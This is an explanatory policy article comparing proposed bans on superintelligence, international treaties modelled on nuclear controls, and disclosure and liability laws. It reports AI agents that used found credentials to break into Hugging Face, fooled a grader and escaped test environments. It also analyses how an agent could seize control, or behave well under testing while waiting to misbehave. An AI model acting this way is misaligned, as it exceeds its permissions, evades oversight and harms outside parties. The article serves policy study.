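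The bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The domestic ban and pause would not depend on other countries agreeing. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address the worry that developers abroad would carry on.

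### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban, the Statement on Superintelligence, is much shorter than either of these designs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published it in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson.

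The Statement makes public consent a separate condition for lifting the ban, whereas the 2024 proposal would relax its ban on proof of safety alone. Under the Statement, a superintelligence that every expert considered safe would remain forbidden if most people did not want one. It would also remain forbidden if the public wanted it but experts were divided on its safety. Requiring public consent makes sense because a superintelligence could put most people out of work or shift power to its owners even if humans controlled it perfectly.

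The Statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether either condition has been met. A public appeal needn't be as exact as a statute, but a legislature that adopted these conditions would have to decide who counts as a scientist in the relevant field, how many of them must agree to make a consensus, and whether to measure buy-in by opinion poll, election or referendum. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act avoids these questions by leaving the decision to a future Congress, which could lift the ban without any scientific support.

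| | Cohen and colleagues (2024) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Statement on Superintelligence (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | A kind of algorithm, above a level of resources | A level of ability, a power to cause one outcome, and six warning signs; during the pause, all development above 10²⁵ operations | A level of ability |
| When it applies | Before training | Before training for the pause; otherwise when a system shows the ability | During development |
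| How long it lasts | Until science can show such agents are safe | Until Congress repeals it; the pause lasts until the department has staff and rules | Until scientists agree and the public consents |
| Who decides | Regulators | Congress, the new department and the courts | Nobody named |

### One coding agent under each design

Suppose a developer plans to build a coding agent by pretraining a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of human text, which takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and then spending another 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement learning episode will be a week-long software project, during which the agent will earn reward steadily as parts of its code pass their tests.

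The agent meets most of the 2024 proposal's definition. It produces plans and prefers those it expects to earn more reward, and a cautious regulator could hardly rule out danger at 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Whether a week counts as a long time horizon remains unclear.

The worked example about seizing control offers one way to answer it. With the same rewards, but an attempt that takes time *k* out of a total *T*, seizing control pays only when its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

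p(T − k) > 0.8T.

With *T* at seven days, *p* has to exceed about 0.80 if the attempt takes an hour, and 0.93 if it takes a day. If it takes 1.4 days or more, no chance of success is high enough. With these invented numbers, a horizon is safely short if it is at most five times as long as the quickest possible seizure.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by the day after one of them found the login credentials. Breaking into one company is far easier than escaping human control for good, so this doesn't prove that a week is too long, but it makes it hard to assume that a week is short enough. A regulator would let the developer go ahead if the minimum horizon were a month, but would refuse if it were a day. After a refusal, the developer could split the practice projects into jobs of a few hours each and apply again, though this would probably make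 the agent less skilled at long projects.

Shorter jobs would make no difference under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The project is seven times over the compute threshold, so it couldn't begin during the pause. Once the department had its rules in place, the developer could obtain a charter, submit its plan and later ask for approval to release the agent. But an agent that can work on software for a week can probably write and debug the code that trains other AI systems, and a court might well find that it "greatly" accelerates AI research, which is one of the Act's warning signs. Then nobody could legally build or keep it. Shrinking the project to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would avoid the pause but not the ban on systems with warning signs, which applies to systems of any size.

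However well the agent programmed, it wouldn't count as superintelligence under the bill's test of ability unless it also beat people in most other domains. For the same reason, the Statement on Superintelligence would allow the developer to build it.

The bill is better at catching dangerous tools, whoever uses them, while the 2024 proposal is better at preventing long-horizon agents from being built. A model that only imitates human text and took 10²⁷ FLOP to train would be legal under the 2024 proposal, subject to controls on who may have a copy. Under the bill, its developer would have to wait for the pause to end, and might then find that the model had learned to deceive people or write attack code. If the grid-maintenance agent with the 30-year horizon needed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the bill would restrict it only if it showed a warning sign. The 2024 proposal would forbid it if regulators had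 set their limit at, say, 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Does the bill ban today's models?

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already use. The sponsors' press release supports this reading, stating that AI models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the bill's list. The companies' disclosures also support it. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's models reached the internet from external testers' environments and broke into the systems of three organisations, and that a Meta model hacked another company after somebody misconfigured a test. Including OpenAI's July incident, models from three large American developers have attacked real systems without permission.

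Tom's Guide gives a milder account, in which the bill would mainly affect future models and wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Weak chatbots may avoid the ban, but it is hard to see how GPT-6 Astra could, since by OpenAI's own assessment it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems.

Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke enthusiastically about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. This answers a complaint about the pause, because a specialised medical model could stay below 10²⁵ operations, but it doesn't address Reason's complaint about the warning signs. The September 23 press release suggests that their breadth is deliberate. In it, Casar promises to "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. Part of the dispute is therefore about policy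 rather than drafting, because the sponsors want some current systems gone and Reason doesn't.

The list as drafted would cover systems that the sponsors probably did not mean to ban. Poker programs routinely bluff people, so a flat ban on systems with "the capacity to deceive humans" would include them. A coding agent that edits its own scaffold would also be covered, because it modifies its own functions. A court might exclude such cases by reading the list in light of the general phrase "could lead to" superintelligence, but a developer facing prison would not want to depend on that. Congress could fix most of these problems by applying the list only above a compute threshold, or by stating how strong an ability has to be.

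The wording about AI research matters most, because Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar told reporters the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Reason notes that the term appears only once in the bill, without a definition. It also cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Lawyers could argue for years about whether doubling the speed counts as "greatly" accelerating AI research. Reason adds that "automate" has no such qualifier, so even a small automated step might count. In November Casar floated a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which would need the definition that the longer bill lacks.

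### Prison for recklessness

Reason's other main objection is that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a substantial risk and consciously disregard it. An executive could therefore go to prison for approving a training run that produced a forbidden ability nobody intended.

That is severe, but a ban limited to intentional violations would rarely apply. Developers often can't predict which abilities a training run will produce, so almost any of them could truthfully deny having intended a forbidden one. The recklessness standard also gives the bill some force before a dangerous system exists, which its definitions don't. A company that starts a run after its own staff have warned of a 30% chance of a forbidden ability is knowingly taking a risk. However, the standard gives executives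 a reason not to ask for forecasts, because they are less likely to be found reckless if they know less about the risks. The law should therefore also require developers to make forecasts.

Reason also complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. The 2024 proposal does this too, and both sets of drafters would accept the description, since they think restricting systems only after they cause harm is too late. Casar made the same point when he said that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", which needs a permit before it can serve food.

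### Better than which humans?

Roll Call describes superintelligence as AI that surpasses both current models and artificial general intelligence, which is still theoretical and would equal human reasoning. The September 3 definition covered both kinds by including systems that "match or exceed" human performance. The sponsors removed the most obvious source of confusion by dropping "match", but some reports still blur the distinction. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", with no mention of how many domains. President Trump has added to the confusion by ordering his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

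The new definition still leaves out which humans a system has to beat. Suppose a system does better than a typical adult in 80 of 100 cognitive domains, better than a trained specialist in 45, and better than the best person alive in 15. Building it would be a crime if the standard were the typical adult, because it exceeds that person's performance in most domains, but legal under either of the other two standards. A human-level system could therefore count as superintelligence if a court chose the typical adult as its standard.

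The choice of domains matters as much as the choice of comparison group. If the list splits mathematics into 30 branches and counts all practical judgement as one domain, a system can exceed human performance in "most" domains while being unable to run a shop. Congress could name both the comparison group and the domains, but developers would then know exactly which abilities to limit to keep a system below the threshold, and a little more training might be enough to take that system over it. The September 3 wording, which included systems that somebody "can easily" modify, would have covered that case.

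## How far are nuclear controls a model?

A ban in one country doesn't bind developers in another, so supporters need a way to make it international, and many look to nuclear weapons controls as a model. Michael Osborne, a co-author of the 2022 paper on reward, made the comparison in January 2023 when he and Cohen gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. Osborne said there was some reason for hope because countries had been "pretty good at regulating the use of nuclear weapons". If everyone came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous, he said, perhaps they could arrive at similar frameworks.

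Osborne credited that condition to Cohen, who had just said that regulation was feasible if countries shared an understanding of the risks. Cohen's only nuclear example was about forecasting. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* reported that the Oxford researchers had advised regulating AI like nuclear weapons, and it quoted Osborne without the "if". The omission matters because countries don't yet share an understanding of AI's risks, and may never.

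### How nuclear controls work

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. Enrichment takes specialised plants, so inspectors who can account for all the material can be fairly confident that nobody is making a bomb from it.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 parties. Five may keep nuclear weapons. The rest promise never to acquire them, and in return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes if they declare their material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and admit its inspectors. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the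 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A separate group of supplier countries restricts exports of equipment that could help a weapons programme.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. That is a respectable record for a treaty meant to keep the number of nuclear states low, but a treaty against building an AI system that could permanently take control from humans would fail if even one such system were built.

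Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written the fullest version of such a treaty, with 15 articles and notes on the precedent for each.

| | Nuclear controls | The draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips |
| Declared sites | Reactors, enrichment plants and stores | Data centres with more than 16 top-end chips |
| Inspectors | The IAEA | A new technical body, alongside US and Chinese intelligence services |
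| Export controls | Nuclear material and equipment | Chips and the machines that make them |
| Restricted knowledge | Bomb designs, which are secret by default under US law | Research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train |
| Inequality | Five states may keep weapons | The same limits for everyone, but only the US and China have a vote |

### An agreement built on chips

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, because they think it could plausibly lead to human extinction. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose an agreement that starts with these two countries and is meant to include every country.

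The agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones are not overseen. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Several models that predate the agreement exceed the 10²⁴ limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The coding agent in the previous section, at 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be 70 times the limit.

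A developer who wants approval must submit all the training code and data. On-site inspectors from both the US and China must then agree in writing, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. The draft doesn't single out long-term planning agents, so the imitators Cohen describes are subject to the same upper limit as other systems. But inspectors who read the code can see what a run rewards and over what period, so they could apply Cohen's distinction to runs between the two thresholds if the parties wanted them to.

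The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition avoids the question of which humans a system has to outperform. The draft also treats any unauthorised training over the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

#### Finding and watching the chips

Each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days it would have to bring them all into monitored facilities and submit a register of their locations, types and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would still count until inspectors had certified its destruction.

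The 16-chip limit is based on how long a training run would take. On optimistic assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training, so N chips take roughly C / (10¹⁵ × N) seconds to complete a run of C operations. Sixteen chips would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years.

| H100-equivalents in one cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for finding all such clusters | Are satellites useful? |
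|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Very |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 | No |

The last target contradicts the 120-day deadline in the draft's main text. The middle rows are more worrying, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which satellites might miss, could break the main limit in 12 days. Scher and colleagues would look for such clusters through sales records, interviews, inspections and whistleblowers. They think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and 1% of the lower figure would be enough for that cluster.

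Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to check what the chips are doing. The draft allows for people on site, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared jobs. Slow network cables could also help, because with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. A data centre with slow cables could run existing models but not train large new ones. Monitoring built into the chips would be less intrusive, but robust versions may take two to five years to develop.

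Under the provision for surprise inspections, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the executive council has unanimously agreed to the inspection. The council starts with two members, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this provision, gives countries no right to refuse a surprise inspection, although no country has yet requested one. In practice, the US and China would have to rely on their own intelligence services to check each other.

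#### Enforcement and costs

If diplomacy and sanctions fail, the draft permits countries to sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware behind a forbidden project. Other parties would promise not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

Scher and colleagues cite operations against Iraq and Iran as their precedents for using force, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The US and China, the two countries best placed to break an AI agreement, both have them. A threat to bomb a data centre would be much less credible against them than against a small state, so they would stay in the agreement mainly because they believed it served them.

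Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI abilities, the US would lose its lead, secrets might leak through inspections, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers. Scher and colleagues think a race carries a greater risk of tyranny, since a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence.

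They also admit that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist and that delay makes the agreement harder to enforce. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it wasn't obvious that running existing models could speed up AI research much. That assumption is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have become much better at the company's own research tasks, so inspectors might have to monitor what existing models do as well as look for new ones.

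### Can countries verify limits on research?

A limit on training compute becomes less effective as developers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If so, 16 unmonitored chips could do in two years' time what takes 144 today. If it falls tenfold each year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, they could do what takes 1,600 today.

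The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but that a halt can't last without it.

Checking research is harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures. Eight target secret projects, 12 target organisations that have declared themselves, five target monitored chips and three target the spread of dangerous models and methods. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be most effective against secret projects. One precedent is a US programme that pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties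 collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Scher favours monitoring known AI companies with software that reads their code and alerts a person only when it finds something suspicious. Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. Someone who secretly discovered a better method might still want a large cluster to exploit it, and large clusters are the easiest to watch.

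The discovery itself may need very little hardware. Scher cites Barnett's earlier estimate that around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft agreement would let anyone own twice that much without registering it, so people could do a good deal of forbidden research on legal, unmonitored equipment. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, which would slow a secret project. The law would also deter people. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

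For now, inspectors could also monitor the people who do frontier AI research. Scher puts the number who matter at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Monitoring people will become less effective as AI takes over the work, because a secret laboratory staffed by AI agents would need chips but hardly any employees who might reveal it.

Scher is uncertain how well countries could verify such limits, and warns that governments could use some of the measures for political repression. That warning is serious because the measures include lie detectors and monitoring software on researchers' computers. Verification of research seems good enough to catch a large company that ignores the limits, but not to rule out a small, careful, state-backed project.

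### Where chips differ from uranium

If a thief takes 25 kilograms of enriched uranium, an inspector can discover the loss by weighing what remains. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so a similar check would not reveal the copying. The draft agreement therefore aims to prevent dangerous models from being trained, but it comes late. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them.

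The limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is meant to keep those models from becoming much more capable. But fine-tuning takes so little compute that a developer could usually stay within the limit, even with a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Sixteen unregistered chips could do 10²³ operations in about ten weeks. Such a run would still need approval, but no inspector would be there to notice it.

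*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a critique from international law, questions the comparison because nuclear energy depends on specific materials that are unevenly spread around the world. It adds that atomic bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide, while AI weapons are likely to be neither. This is a strong objection to controlling the *use* of AI, since a few chips can run a powerful model, but a weaker one to controlling the training of the largest models. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them. This concentration makes the chip supply unusually easy to monitor at the source, although China is building its own supply chain.

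A bigger problem is that AI chips have many civilian uses. Weapons-grade uranium in an undeclared building is almost certainly a violation, but an inspector who finds AI chips in a declared building still has to work out whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden agent. Overly strict chip controls would also cost far more than controls on enriched uranium, because so many businesses use the chips.

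*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists other differences. Governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies lead in AI and will probably keep developing it whatever governments do. The private sector's role matters for politics, since companies can lobby, but it matters less for inspection, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

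Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in strategic value, which may be more serious. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it is sure it could strike back after an attack. A nuclear power can therefore accept a limit and still feel safe. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. A country that accepts a limit on AI may therefore worry that a rival is secretly moving ahead.

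The world saw what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but nobody has seen an AI system take control from people. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was serious but didn't come close to that. Some scientists foresaw the nuclear danger. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his concerns about an arms race to Winston Churchill in May 1944, more than a year before the first test. But proposals for international control became widespread only after the bombs had fallen. If AI follows the same pattern, governments won't act until after a disaster, which would be too late for the disasters Cohen's argument is about, because people wouldn't survive them.

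### Would anyone race to press the button?

Cohen thinks countries could still agree, because a technology that kills its owner is not worth racing for. Cohen asked the MPs to imagine a button on Mars that is labelled "geopolitical dominance" but kills everyone, and argued that if every country understood what it did, none would race to reach it.

The argument works if everyone is certain. An invented example shows what happens when they aren't. Suppose a government values dominance at 1, a rival's dominance at −1 and everyone's death at −10, and believes that the button kills everyone with probability *p* and otherwise works as labelled. If the rival stays at home, pressing is worth

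(1 − p) − 10p,

which is positive when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. A government that puts the risk at 2% will go to Mars, while one that puts it at 30% will not.

Suppose the more worried government is sure that its rival will press ahead. Staying out no longer prevents the catastrophe, and it is worth −10p − (1 − p) because the rival wins if there is no catastrophe. Joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth −10p, which is better at any *p* below 1. An unconvinced government can therefore draw a frightened one into the race, although a race may itself increase the danger by making both sides careless, which is a reason to stay out.

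Cohen's condition therefore requires each government to believe that the danger is high, and either to know that the other believes this too or to be able to see that the other isn't building the system. Inspections can help with the second requirement but not the first. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction from future AI at around 10%. With these invented values, that risk is barely enough to stop a government from building the system, and only if it trusts its rival.

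AI development also differs from a trip to the button because each new model may bring money and military advantages along the way, and nobody knows which will be the first that people can't control. Cohen argues that countries could ban the dangerous designs and still get enormous economic value from safer ones, which would reduce the temptation. If dominance were worth only 0.2 because permitted AI already supplied most of what the government wanted, pressing would be worthwhile only when *p* was below about 2%. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would allow less of that value, because its ceiling also applies to safer designs unless the technical body makes an exception.

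### The plan that failed in 1946

The United States proposed international control of nuclear technology soon after it built the bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to a United Nations commission on June 14, 1946, and described the decision as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Carnegie Endowment, *The Quick and the Dead*, 2005). An international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, describes the plan as the first formal American proposal of its kind.

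The Soviet Union answered within days with its own plan, and the negotiations had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946, when Baruch presented the plan, the American administration had already given up whatever hope it had for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical proposals can win broad support in a crisis, but the support may be shallow or cynical.

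Both governments knew what an atomic bomb did, so understanding the danger was not enough to produce a deal. This tests Cohen's claim only partly, because the bomb gave its owner an advantage. The button would be a better comparison only if governments believed that advanced AI offers no such advantage.

The Baruch Plan's unfairness also hurt it. According to the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the Soviet Union would have had to accept intrusive inspections in exchange for a promise that the US would eventually give up its bombs. Hatz's (2025) review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that draws the lesson for AI that a proposal locking in one country's lead won't look fair to that country's rivals.

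Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful without being close, since finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is valuable. The Baruch Plan and the more successful diplomacy that followed both support this view. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, from a group that campaigns for limits on AI, credits the arms talks of the 1970s with letting each side check on the other from a distance, which reduced the need for inspectors on the ground. Remote checks would work for the largest data centres but not for 1,000 chips in a warehouse.

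According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. By then, each had a large arsenal. Countries that want to prevent a dangerous AI system from existing can't wait until both sides have one, so they would have to reach a similar understanding from theory and smaller incidents.

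The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids Baruch's mistake on AI models, since it asks the leading country to give up its lead. It may repeat the mistake on chips, because it restricts research into better chip manufacturing and requires both US and Chinese consent before any country can buy chip-making equipment. China's chip industry trails those of the US and its partners, so these rules could keep it behind for decades.

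## What are the alternatives to a ban?

Countries may take years to agree on a ban, and many people who worry about advanced AI would prefer another policy anyway. The alternatives range from making developers publish safety plans to building powerful systems that have no goals. Each must address the risk, raised by Cohen and colleagues, that an agent behaves well in every test because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

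### Disclosure and risk management

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Act. The count includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model, so developers can't avoid the threshold by building a model in stages. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties.

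These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous and what they do if it is. They choose their own thresholds. The framework must cover use inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

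New York's RAISE Act copies most of this but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office that can write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a similar law. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

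| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Presumed to apply above 10²⁵ |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
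| Can officials take a model off the market? | No | No | Yes |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for laws like California's. Policymakers risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act early, and leaving society exposed if they wait. A disclosure law eases this dilemma by producing the evidence that later laws will need. Because developers have most of the expertise, the law lets them choose their methods, but it also gives officials the means to check what they report. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because detailed rules can't keep up with changes in AI.

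Disclosure does little to reduce the risk from an agent that can't be safely tested. Its developer could publish an honest report that the agent passed a thousand tests, and release the agent the same day. An agent that hides its intentions also produces no incidents to report until it acts.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" may miss even clumsier agents. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face physically injured nobody, so it could probably qualify only under a clause about models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, and it requires the behaviour to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The July agents did set out to fool a grader, and ExploitGym wasn't designed to provoke deception, but lawyers could dispute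 whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Enforcement is another weakness. In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. A year later the state sued OpenAI over the July break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the allegation is true, it supports the Carnegie report's argument for verification much more than its argument for trust.

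California's government seems to agree that disclosure isn't enough. Two days after filing the suit, the state published recommendations that include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### Permission on proof

A stricter approach is to bar a developer from continuing until it has made a convincing argument that its system is safe. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a popular version for AI, in which a company must argue that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If independent auditors aren't convinced, the company halts development until it addresses their concerns.

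The attraction is that uncertainty counts against the developer, so the regulator wouldn't need to prove that an agent was dangerous before refusing it. In the earlier Bayes example, an agent that had passed a hundred tests of the same kind still had about a 9.5% chance of being unsafe. A regulator who required a chance below 1% would refuse that agent however many such tests it passed. The developer would then need better evidence, such as a mathematical proof or a design that gives the agent no reason to seize control.

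Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar on November 30, 2026. He would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The government could also block a release or a training run that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". That last power differs from permission on proof because the government would have to show that the risk was unacceptable, and it might have no evidence of this if an agent passed every test.

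Westover, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks permission on proof would fail in practice. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on personal judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous development could continue with official approval. Westover also compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, which is unwise if the brakes might be weaker than expected. Blocking deployment also doesn't protect a company's methods from thieves, who could use them to build a dangerous model elsewhere.

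Westover would rather slow all the work down now, with rules that don't require anyone to judge a particular model. Such rules could forbid companies to use any model less than six months old for AI research, or cap the computing power they use for that research.

These criticisms are strong against auditors who approve whatever they can't fault, and weaker against a rule that requires refusal when there is no good argument for a system's safety. But if nobody can make that argument for any capable long-term planner, a strict regulator will refuse them all, and the policy will effectively be a ban. It would differ from the 2024 proposal mainly in that officials would refuse projects one at a time, and a developer with a convincing new design could apply without waiting for a change in the law.

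Developers would also need approval before training a new model, or at least before giving it tools and an internet connection. Approval required only at release would have come too late for OpenAI's internal research model, which did its damage in July without ever being on sale.

### Governing agents in use

A third approach is to accept that companies will build agents and focus on what happens when the agents act. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, who co-wrote the *Science* proposal, starts from the law and economics of human agents. Employers, clients and shareholders rely on people who know more than they do, may exceed their authority and may put their own interests first. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and punishment. Kolt argues that these may work poorly on AI agents, which act very fast and on a large scale and make decisions that are hard to interpret.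 He therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and settle who is liable for them.

Chan and colleagues describe some of that infrastructure in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). An identifier would show that a request comes from an agent rather than a person, and could name the company responsible for the agent. Real-time monitoring would flag or stop suspicious actions, and activity logs would let investigators reconstruct what happened.

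After Hugging Face announced the July break-in, OpenAI took four days to connect it with its own agents. Hugging Face could have known whom to call on the first day if the agents' requests had carried an identifier. But agents that break in with somebody else's login credentials are unlikely to attach one. Identification therefore works best where services refuse any agent without an identifier, though an agent could still pretend to be a person. The investigators found OpenAI's logs more useful.

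Liability makes developers pay for harm. Its supporters can argue that a developer knows its own systems better than any legislator does, so it will choose sensible precautions if it must pay for mistakes. California's suit is an early test. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state relies on laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices, which are not specific to AI.

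The fines California is seeking are small, at $2,500 per proven violation for each of two defendants. Even if a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents as a separate violation by both, the fines would total about $3.5 million. The state has also asked for court orders to change OpenAI's practices and for any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter much more than the fines.

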